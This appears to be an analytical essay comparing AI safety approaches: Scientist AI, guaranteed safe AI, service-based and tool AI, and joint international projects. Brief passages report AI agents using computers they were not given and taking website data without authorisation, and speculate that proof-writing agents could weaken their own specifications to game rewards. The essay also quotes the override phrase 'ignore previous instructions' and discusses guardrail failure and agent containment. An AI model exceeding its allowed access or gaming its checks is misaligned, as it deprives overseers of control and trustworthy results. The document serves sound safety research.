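Bengio and colleagues assume independent errors in their own example. A guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require 100 misjudged replies to each of them. If each error has a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They caution that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

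Complete independence between errors is unrealistic because the same parameters produce all of a network's answers. A predictor that mistakes gradual manipulation for encouragement with one user will probably do so with the next. Even a rare flaw of this kind can dominate the calculation. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw that causes all 40 errors, and the errors are otherwise independent, the chance of all 40 occurring together is about one in a thousand. The risk therefore depends mainly on how often training produces shared flaws, which we can't estimate by multiplying the small probabilities of individual errors.

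The design gives some reason to expect fewer such errors. A broad misunderstanding would make many other answers wrong, which would increase the loss, so training would tend to correct it. It would also produce contradictions when someone asked the same question in different words. The requirements also reserve a minimum share of training for questions about harm. These pressures should work well against a general confusion about manipulation, but less well against a narrow blind spot about a rare hazard. If the blind spot comes from missing data, the posterior will have it too. The theorem measures harm by the posterior, so it would not count the predictor as dangerous.

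A single large mistake is enough to cause some harms. If an agent proposes 40 harmful actions and the guardrail has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing each one, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. The argument that harm requires many coordinated errors does not apply in such cases, and a guardrail on a hacking agent would have this problem.

### Goals and knowledge that could stay hidden

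Some critics argue that accurate prediction is itself a goal, and that a capable system might seek more computing power or a more predictable world to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training records are fixed, so influencing the world cannot improve the predictor's score. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so long plans are harder to carry out. This answers the worry about what training rewards, but a goal-seeking process could still arise inside the network because it happened to make good predictions. For that case, Bengio and colleagues rely on the bound. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that predictors containing such a process make up an exponentially small part of all possible ones.

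In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter thought the 2025 proposal distinguished too sharply between agents and predictors. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when someone plays the moves it rates best. The commenter also pointed out that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, which would leave a very capable system free to choose among sets of consistent answers. The 2026 design is meant to give weight to every explanation that fits, which would remove this freedom from a perfect predictor but not necessarily from an approximate one.

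A reply in the same discussion made the more modest claim that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent when it depends on outcomes, especially distant ones reached through a long series of actions. Scientist AI is at the safe end of that range. This claim is easier to accept than a very small numerical bound and would still be a good reason to develop the design.

A system might also represent something internally that it never reports, and researchers call the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI offers a partial solution, because a user can ask whether a claim is true rather than what people say about it, and because the Explainer must state its hypotheses in words. Knowledge that the system can't put into words might stay hidden. Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but maintains that it will not lie. This distinction is useful for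 a guardrail because an uncertain estimate of harm tends to block an action, while a confident but false "safe" lets it through.

### Turning human text into evidence

The largest practical gap is contextualisation, because Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but provide no finished algorithm. A program would have to sort enormous amounts of text into facts and claims, and a fabricated measurement that it accepted as a fact would mislead the predictor. Treating most text as claims reduces this danger but leaves few plain facts on subjects such as politics or psychology.

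To make up for this, the Explainer must always consider the truth of a claim as one possible reason why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues assume that truth will usually explain people's claims better than a separate story for each speaker. That seems reasonable for the boiling point of a liquid, which many people have measured, but less convincing when many people repeat the same mistake or share a motive to mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe these as premises that researchers need to test.

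*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the earlier proposal, expresses doubt that anyone can build a formal language that matches reality, and warns that training on human text brings back the risk of imitating malicious characters. The 2026 design avoids much of the first problem by using natural language as well as mathematics and code. The risk of imitation depends on whether contextualisation works.

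The same post argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because observational data often fit several causal explanations. Scientist AI could still learn about causes from records of people's experiments, and its predictions could help them choose new ones. But it would probably learn more slowly than an agent that could run its own experiments.

### Predictions that change the outcome

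Suppose a public forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing keeps its customers calm, while a forecast of 90% starts a run on the bank. Either forecast could be accurate if published. The predictor can estimate what would follow from each, but it can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

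*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places this ambiguity in the Scaffold. It proposes that the guardrail work with a range of probabilities for harm and use the upper end when choosing whether to release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. This would make the guardrail more cautious when the risk is unclear. In the bank example, though, whoever writes the Scaffold's criteria has considerable power over what happens, even if the predictor is completely honest.

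### Agents and other uses outside the bound

A user could ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Together, the user and the predictor would then act as an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* adds that an answer about curing cancer might include a plan to build an agent. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that the argument against hidden goals covers only the predictor without such additions, and that leaving them out is a governance commitment, because nothing in the system prevents them. This connects the design to the problem of coordination, since anyone who copied the predictor could remove the guardrail. The weights would need protection, and developers would need rules about what they may build around the predictor.

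Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to goals that arise inside a single predictor. They exclude:

- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm
- honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power
- agents and other larger systems built on top of the predictor
- several predictors that interact
- hostile queries and deliberately manipulated training data.

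Contextualisation might help with hostile queries, since the system would treat the words "ignore previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote them. It would not stop an attack on the contextualising program itself. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent verification and operational controls, which is sensible given this list of exclusions.

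### What researchers have tested

The July paper proposes experiments but reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. In November 2026, the experimental work on LawZero's research page used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while they processed a sentence, then asked which sentence had been affected. All the models could detect and locate the disturbances, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might learn to tell training from ordinary use. That is a reason to worry about today's models, but the experiments didn't test Scientist AI. LawZero may have run other experiments, since the page doesn't list all of its work.

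*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a related idea by giving risk forecasts to ordinary language-model agents. One agent, handling an appeal to restore a video, received a risk score of zero, treated this as confirmation that it had met the procedural conditions, and filed the dispute as planned. The forecast was only advice, whereas Scientist AI's guardrail could block an action. But a guardrail that wrongly rated an action as low-risk would let it through, and people might check the action less carefully because it had passed.

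Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that building honesty into AI requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process data. A cheap first test would apply both changes to an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues think this could provide evidence about safety and reasoning, but their full design doesn't start from an existing model. A converted model might keep habits it had learned by imitation, so good results would support the method without confirming the safety argument. If the model continued to flatter users, or gave very different probabilities to two versions of the same question, developers would know before paying for a full-scale training run that the method needed more work.

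## Systems limited by proof, and systems limited by scope

Scientist AI's guardrail blocks an action when the predictor's estimate of the risk is too high, so it is only as reliable as that estimate. Guaranteed safe AI is stricter, allowing a system to act only if a checkable proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, shows that it meets a written safety requirement. Other designs limit each system's scope, either by dividing the work among many systems that each do one job or by not giving any single system the full set of abilities that makes an agent dangerous.

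### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its name. It starts from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A million miles without an accident is good evidence that a self-driving car is safe, but only on similar roads and among drivers who behave similarly. Engineers once had the same problem with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

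Their design has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what the designers don't know.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only what the system does. An untrusted AI can even write the proof, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it, even if it was very hard to find.

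Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from 0 (no measurable assurance) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Standard tests and automated attacks on the system score between 1 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

### A controller for a small power grid

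Great Britain's electricity grid will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Researchers have trained AI controllers for this kind of task, but grid operators haven't adopted them because they lack safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A much smaller, invented example shows what a guarantee would involve.

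Suppose a neural network controls the batteries on an island whose grid should run at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply. The batteries can supply or absorb up to 3 megawatts. The world model is

frequency in one second = frequency now + 0.1 × (battery output + surplus from everything else),

with frequency in hertz and power in megawatts. The surplus can take any value between −2 and +2 at any moment, so the model doesn't have to predict when people will switch on their kettles. The specification is that the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz for the next hour.

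The verifier has to show that the network's response keeps the next frequency within the limits, whatever the current frequency and surplus. If *x* is the current deviation from 50 hertz, the response is safe when

−3 − 10*x* ≤ battery output ≤ 3 − 10*x*.

At exactly 50 hertz, any output the batteries can produce is safe. At 50.5 hertz they must absorb at least 2 megawatts, because a surplus of 2 megawatts could otherwise push the frequency over the limit. The verifier checks that the network obeys this rule at every frequency in the range, whereas a test would check only a sample. If every second that starts within the limits also ends within them, then an hour that starts within the limits also ends within them.

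The batteries also must not run empty or fill up. If they start with at least 3 megawatt-hours stored and the same amount of free space, they can't do either within an hour, ignoring losses. After that hour, the controller needs a new certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest time-limited permissions like this because a shorter period is easier to verify.

The proof covers every response the network could give, including untested ones, but not events outside the model. If a power station fails and leaves a shortfall of 5 megawatts when the frequency is already 49.5 hertz, the frequency will fall to 49.3 hertz a second later even if the batteries supply their full 3 megawatts. A broken meter or a hacker who alters its readings could also push the frequency outside its limits despite the proof. The specification protects only what it mentions, so a controller that could disconnect customers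 might keep the frequency within its limits by cutting off a hospital.

One remedy, which Ammann proposes in *Safeguarded AI*, is to certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a single system. In the example, full battery output should raise the frequency by at least 0.1 hertz, even with the largest shortfall the model allows for. If the frequency falls instead, the monitor can detect that the model no longer holds and switch to the backup, which might disconnect factories that have agreed in advance.

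A real grid has far too many possible states for such a short proof. Ammann proposes using a neural certificate, a learned mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is stable. It works somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the height always falls, the ball must end up near the bottom. An AI system finds such a function, which is the hard part, and a small, trusted program checks it.

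Even a perfect proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, the specification holds for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each second, that probability is at least 99.6% over an hour, 92% over a day and 7% over a month. The true figures could be much higher, since an error in the model won't always cause harm. But only a better model, not a longer or better proof, would raise the guaranteed minimum.

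### The British programme and its change of course

The largest test of this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other systems act in sensitive fields only after checking their safety. Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024. Gatekeepers were purely hypothetical at the time, as t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* pointed out, and formal verification worked only on fairly small systems.

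ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning for the gatekeeper, and applications. Possible test domains included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, including an Oxford group that studies the coordination of grid devices.

The machine-learning part never reached its main phase. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to carry it out, but cancelled the competition in November 2025 and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway.

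In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority, but it allowed the first-phase projects to run to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives the further reason that timely international consensus on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

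This changed the purpose of the programme. A gatekeeper would have replaced today's way of deploying agents, and would have protected the world only if the main developers adopted it. Verified software can protect a hospital or a power company even if no AI developer changes its design. ARIA's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether gatekeepers could work, but it does show that a well-funded supporter came to doubt that developers and governments would agree on them in time.

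Results from the physical applications are modest so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful preparation, but ARIA has not reported any gatekeeper controlling a working grid or supply chain.

The cybersecurity work is newer. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call offered £2.5–3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Those teams will work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA will have a separate group attack each verified system. The attacks may be as informative as the proofs, because an attacker will look for what the specification left out.

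### What AI-written proofs have changed

Proof has its best record in software. In an American military research programme, software with a verified core withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proofs took twenty years for that core, an operating-system kernel called seL4, and six years for CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

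In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof for the encryption software of the messaging app Signal, the product of a four-week project. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for different kinds of agent, such as specification writers and proof workers.
2. The agents wrote a formal description of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way programs run on it.
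3. Researchers and agents drafted specifications for the encryption, which led to about 1.2 million lines of proof about the protocol's mathematical reasoning.
4. The agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the finished program matches those specifications, instruction by instruction, and flagged 1% of the codebase for human review.

These steps contain all the parts of a guaranteed safe design. The description of the processor is the world model, the encryption requirements are the specification, and the proofs are written in Lean, which comes with a program that checks them. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that DeepMind also ran its method on older versions of the software with known flaws, and the method could not verify them. This is good evidence that the specification was strict enough to catch real mistakes.

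Comparing four weeks with twenty years is not entirely fair. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Signal's developers had already verified some of the code, which made the job quicker, and DeepMind hasn't disclosed the project's cost. The proof covers parts of the protocol, not the whole app. Someone who installs spyware on a phone can still read the messages on its screen. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

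Even so, the result removes much of the doubt about one part of the 2024 proposal, the hope that AI could take over proof-writing. Dalrymple and colleagues had described this work as a heavy burden that required rare skills, but AI can now largely do it for well-defined software. This is useful because ordinary bug-hunting never shows how many bugs remain. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that British government pilots used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities. An attacker may need only one that the pilots missed, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

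No one can read 6.5 million lines of proof, so people have to trust the checking program and the specification. Ammann therefore expects human attention to move to specifications and assumptions. Dalrymple thinks proofs are much harder to cheat on than tests, since a proof has to hold in every case. That is true when the specification is fixed, but if the agents that write the proofs also write the specification, they could make it too weak, either by mistake or because training rewarded them for finishing proofs.

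AI-written proofs could also be useful to countries that don't trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a data centre whose management system provably enforces a legal limit on computation. A rival's inspectors could check the certificate without trusting whoever wrote the software. They would still need evidence that the data centre was actually running the verified software, and that no other chips were in use elsewhere.

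### How much of the world a model can cover

Processors are unusually easy to model because engineers design them to follow written rules. The dispute over guaranteed safe AI is mostly about whether useful proofs are possible for systems that nobody designed this way, such as a human cell or a bank run.

Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems and define guardrails for them. They point out that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson replies that a theorem that is true of a model may be false of the world. He is very sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. At best, he expects proofs about rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the physical world over short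 periods.

A machine that makes DNA to order is a good test case because supporters of the approach often mention it. A designer can prove that the machine will refuse every sequence on a list. But proving that it will never make anything dangerous requires a model of which sequences are dangerous, and no complete model exists. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to show whether a molecule is toxic, since toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

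In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Young's theoretical objection, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, is that even simplified versions of the task in which a system verifies the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This doesn't rule out proofs for particular systems, especially ones that engineers have designed to be easy to verify.

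Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. Finally, an AI could take control from people only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, accurate world models must be possible too.

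The last reply is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to cover everything that could happen, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. An AI might also model people well enough to manipulate them, but in a form that nobody can inspect. The first two replies are convincing, but they defend a more modest approach than the one Tegmark and Omohundro described. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, says in response to Dickson that the approach aims for a stated, checkable limit on the probability of harm and doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero.

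Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list everything people might do, without estimating how likely each action is, and that the verifier should require safety in every case. The grid example treats electricity customers this way. It works there because customers affect the controller only by changing the surplus, and the model limits the size of that change.

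A chatbot has no such limit, because a person might do almost anything after reading its advice. A verifier that considered every possible reaction would therefore approve almost no answers. A supporter of the approach suggested using it for AI that could exploit human psychology. In response, a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write such a specification, and what share of valuable work would remain if AI could do only verifiable tasks. Nobody has a good estimate of that share, but it seems large in software and chip design, moderate in industrial control, and very small in work that consists of talking to people.

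A monitor is useful even if designers believe in their guarantee, though another commenter on the same post thought planning for one would then be pointless. A proof rules out bad decisions within the model, but it can't detect when the model has stopped matching reality, which is what the monitor is for. Aircraft have both certified software and pilots for much the same reason.

### Designing a drug with many services

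Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a safety specification is easier to write for a system that does one task than for a general assistant. That is also an argument for building many specialised systems. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, had already described an economy of such systems as "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

In Sotala's (2020) summary, a service delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. It can still be extremely capable. A superhuman translator would count as a service, even though it would need to know a lot about history, science and engineering.

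In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler starts from the fact that people produce AI systems through research and development, which is a collection of tasks. As developers automate these tasks, AI gets better at producing new AI services. The result, he argues, is a collection of services that can do any job, including creating a service for a new need. The collection as a whole has general intelligence, but no single system in it has to be an agent with long-term goals. Drexler called his account mostly a description of where technology was going and only partly a recommendation.

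Designing a drug could work like this, in an invented example:

| Service | What it delivers | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | A ranked list of proteins that may drive the disease | Reads published research only |
| Molecule generator | 10,000 candidates that might block one protein | Fixed computing budget, no access to the laboratory |
| Toxicity check | An estimated risk for each candidate | Can reject molecules but not propose them |
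| Synthesis planner | Recipes for the 20 best candidates | Refuses controlled substances |
| Laboratory robot | Samples and test results | Makes only what a chemist has approved |

People choose the disease, the protein and the molecules worth making. Each service stops when it has delivered its result. If the project needs a new kind of test, another service builds one. An agent whose only goal is to find a successful drug might falsify test data or seek more computing power. With these separate services, the molecule generator never sees the test data, and extra computing power would not help the robot do its task.

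The division makes it easier to find mistakes, because a chemist can compare what each service received with what it delivered. But someone could still use the same services to design poisons, by keeping the candidates that the toxicity check rates as most dangerous. The safety requirement therefore has to cover the whole chain. For automated medical research, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a requirement that limits how harmful the molecules it identifies may be.

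### Avoiding the dangerous combination

Drexler expected services to be a natural way to organise AI. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks that companies are building something different and that society has to stop them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy (acting without help), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He wants developers to wait until they can guarantee that systems combining all three are secure before building them.

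Aguirre uses the term "Tool" AI for systems that lack a high level of at least one of the properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can outperform any scientist at that task, but it has no autonomy and can do nothing else. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent, but its user decides what to do with the answers. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from advanced AI.

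Guaranteed safe AI is one way to provide the guarantee he requires for lifting the ban. But guarantees are hardest to provide for general systems that deal with people. If proof were the only acceptable evidence, the ban on the full combination might last indefinitely.

The three properties also differ in how easily someone can add them to a finished system. A programmer can make a chatbot autonomous with a short loop that carries out its suggestions, much as a user could turn Scientist AI's predictor into an agent. To make a protein predictor general, a developer would have to train what is effectively a new model, at great expense. Limits on generality should therefore last longer than limits on autonomy. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to their proof-writing AI, which would learn only mathematics and computer science and so would have little information it could use to influence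 the wider world.

### Whether tools stay tools

Critics of both proposals argue that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful, as the drug example shows. Suppose refining a molecule takes 200 rounds of computer design at ten minutes each, and a chemist needs four hours to review a round. The work takes about 33 hours without reviews and 833 hours if the chemist reviews every round, so a competitor who removes the chemist finishes 25 times sooner.

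Events in 2025 and 2026 have mostly proved the critics right. In a 2025 interview with the podcast network TWiT, Aguirre said that AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". By spring 2026, in a test that Ammann cites, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program on its own. The job would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Even Safeguarded AI, which set out to restrict what AI systems could do, now plans its tools around "fleets of AI agents". Companies have also kept developing agents after serious accidents. In October the British government said it would prepare procedures for incidents involving agents. The minister for AI mentioned an OpenAI agent that had obtained information from an Australian government website without authorisation.

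Drexler's account has held up better as a description of how people organise AI work. DeepMind's Signal project had specification writers, proof workers and orchestrators, much like a set of services. But DeepMind created these roles by giving written instructions to agents running on a general model, Gemini 4 Carbon. An agent told to write specifications still has all the model's other abilities, unlike a service that can't design a poison because it has never learned chemistry. The division of labour therefore lasts only as long as the agent follows its instructions or something else restrains it.

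The Hugging Face break-in shows that a bounded task may guarantee little. On paper, each of OpenAI's isolated test agents came close to being a service, and Sotala's summary counts agents that learn by reward in separate episodes as services. Yet the test agents used computers that nobody had given them. A limit on resources has to be built into the system or its surroundings, because stating it in the task description won't enforce it. Proof could help enforce such limits, and agent containment is among the targets of ARIA's cybersecurity projects. A verified test environment could close the software flaws through which agents might escape, though it would not make the agents honest.

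Hardly any rule discouraged agents during these two years, so the record doesn't show that tools would always lose to them. The advantage of agents also depends on the work. In software, an agent gets results within seconds, so waiting for a person wastes most of the time. In the drug example, a chemist who reviews only the five batches that go to the laboratory adds 20 hours to the 33 hours of computing. That delay would hardly matter, because making and testing the molecules could take weeks. People could keep control of the physical steps without slowing the work much, but agents would probably take over the computer design between those steps.

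A ban on the full combination would be harder to maintain. A company that offers a capable general model can refuse to connect it to tools, watch for customers who run it in a loop, and close their accounts. But once a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it in a loop. Aguirre's rule would therefore have to restrict the release of highly capable general models, even those meant only to answer questions.

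## Joint international projects

Aguirre's ban does not settle who would build the most dangerous systems if someone learned to make them secure. One answer is a joint project, an organisation through which several states develop AI together. Supporters often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 to share equipment too expensive for any one country. CERN's member states fund it directly, and each has one vote on its council, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute.

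People use the term "joint international project" for at least three different things. One is a research centre that would study AI safety while companies kept building the most capable systems. Another is a public competitor that would build its own advanced models. A third is an exclusive project that would take over development of the most capable systems from companies.

The table shows one version of each. The research centre follows Chatham House's description. The public competitor comes from *Building CERN for AI* (2025) by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The exclusive project is the version the philosopher William MacAskill prefers in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (January 2026).

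| | Research centre | Public competitor | Exclusive project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States with one vote each, as at CERN | EU and neighbouring EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; others could join with fewer rights | Nine founding countries; others can buy in, but the United States has 52% of the votes |
| Funding | Direct government contributions | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, governments and companies | Members' investments, which earn a share of the profits |
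| Security | Must protect any company models it studies | Sensitive work stays at a secure central site | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to kill switches |
| Results | Shared tests, auditing tools and datasets | Open models at first, restricted ones as the risks grow | The project owns its models |
| Private companies | Stay at the frontier and give the centre access | Help pay for the project and license its models | Build models under contract and need permission for large training runs |

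### Research beside the companies

A research centre could do work that companies have little reason to fund, such as public tests of a model's reliability. It could also include researchers from countries with little computing power. Like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues suggested, the centre would depend on companies for access to the most capable models. Some tests may require a copy of the model, which creates another opportunity for theft. Chatham House adds that some risks appear only once people use a system, so a laboratory would miss them.

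A centre that worked on alternative designs would depend less on the companies, because it could train its own models. But it would need far more computing power than a centre that only tested other people's models. Data centres are quicker to expand than particle accelerators. A computing centre can start small and add chips, whereas CERN's largest accelerator took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build.

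### A public competitor in two tracks

The Centre for Future Generations wants an institution that strengthens Europe's economy and security from the start and could one day work on the world's most advanced models. It would run research in two ways:

- **Distributed programmes** would follow ARPA, the American agency that built the internet's precursor. A programme director would have wide freedom to fund universities and companies across Europe.
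- **In-house teams** would handle sensitive research, and work that needs close collaboration over years, such as training large models.

Each director would spend three months refining and defending a plan before the leadership chose a security level and one of these two forms. Programmes would last five to seven years. At least a quarter of the institution's resources would go to basic research. This could include work on systems with mathematical limits on what they may do, like those ARIA set out to build. National representatives would control the strategy, and companies would only advise.

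About €25 billion of the initial budget would pay for data centres. AI chips last around four years, so the members would soon have to pay for new ones. The centre recommends a legal form called a Joint Undertaking, which the EU already uses for its supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC. EuroHPC began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, but had trouble hiring specialists and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

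The institution would publish its early models for anyone to use. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies. Beyond a second danger threshold, it would keep the weights and sell only access. This is more cautious than publishing everything, but it would gradually turn a research institute into an AI company.

The project could also worsen the race it was meant to improve. If it fell well behind, it would have little influence on how companies build frontier models, and if it caught up, any agreement on pace would have to include one more developer. The centre argues that a trustworthy European model would set an example and win customers in fields such as medicine and manufacturing. That would put pressure on other developers only if buyers could tell that the model was more trustworthy and would accept any loss of capability.

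### What the European Union has set up

The EU's own project is much smaller. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a "virtual institute" that the European Commission envisioned as a "CERN for AI", according to EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025). The Commission launched a pilot on 3 November 2025 with €107 million, less than 0.4% of the lowest estimate for the centre's plan. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* reports that €75 million is for research networks and doctoral training. A further €600 million supports access to "gigafactories", which are planned large AI computing sites. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission expects to choose them by early 2027, with construction to follow later that year.

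Most of RAISE concerns the use of AI in other sciences. According to DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI*, the part that studies AI itself had a €17 million call for proposals. In June 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase and looking for academic advisers. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reported that the Commission announced pledges of support from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and others at a summit in Dublin. Mistral and CERN will develop a large physics model. RAISE is therefore a fairly loosely organised research centre alongside the companies. In its *Response to the call for evidence*, the Centre for Future Generations had advised the Commission to give RAISE a physical hub, independence from the Commission and a large share of Europe's public computing power.

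Europe has pursued the competitor separately. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. The consortium won up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*. Here a private company leads the work on publicly provided computers.

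On 2 December seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes it as a nonprofit laboratory whose shareholder would be a public consortium. The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, would contribute €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The founders haven't yet decided who may reuse the results.

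The seven governments are also considering 100 million hours of chip time a year, which would keep about 11,400 chips busy around the clock. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that comes to

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This would be enough for serious experiments, provided the governments can offer many of the chips in one place. The laboratory plans to study new learning methods and models of the physical world, work whose profits are too distant for many investors. Profits from alternative designs are also too distant, so the laboratory could be a good place to develop them. But its stated purpose is European independence and scientific progress, and nothing announced so far commits it to safer designs.

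### The case for a temporary monopoly

An exclusive project is a much larger change. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, describes one version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing group of countries and companies would first build secure chips and data centres. They would then agree on a safety plan, and only then combine their methods and computing power to train much more capable systems. Finally, they would spread the benefits around the world. Security has to come first because otherwise someone could steal what the project built.

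Brundage argues that competition wastes scarce expertise, since the best security engineer and the best safety researcher may work for different companies. A single project far ahead of everyone else could also take its time. He largely leaves open who would own the results, and is unsure how to handle military uses. He also warns that a member with a secret AI project could vote to slow the joint project while its own caught up.

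MacAskill fills in many of these details, though he expects to be wrong about many of them. He wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, for three reasons:

- It could slow down at the most dangerous time, when AI was rapidly improving AI. Even pauses of a few months could be very valuable.
- It could develop protective uses of AI early, even if they brought less profit or military advantage, and forbid the most dangerous ones.
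- It would have an easier time keeping the model weights secure.

The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly owned communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. One or more companies would develop the models under contract. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The arrangement would be provisional, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

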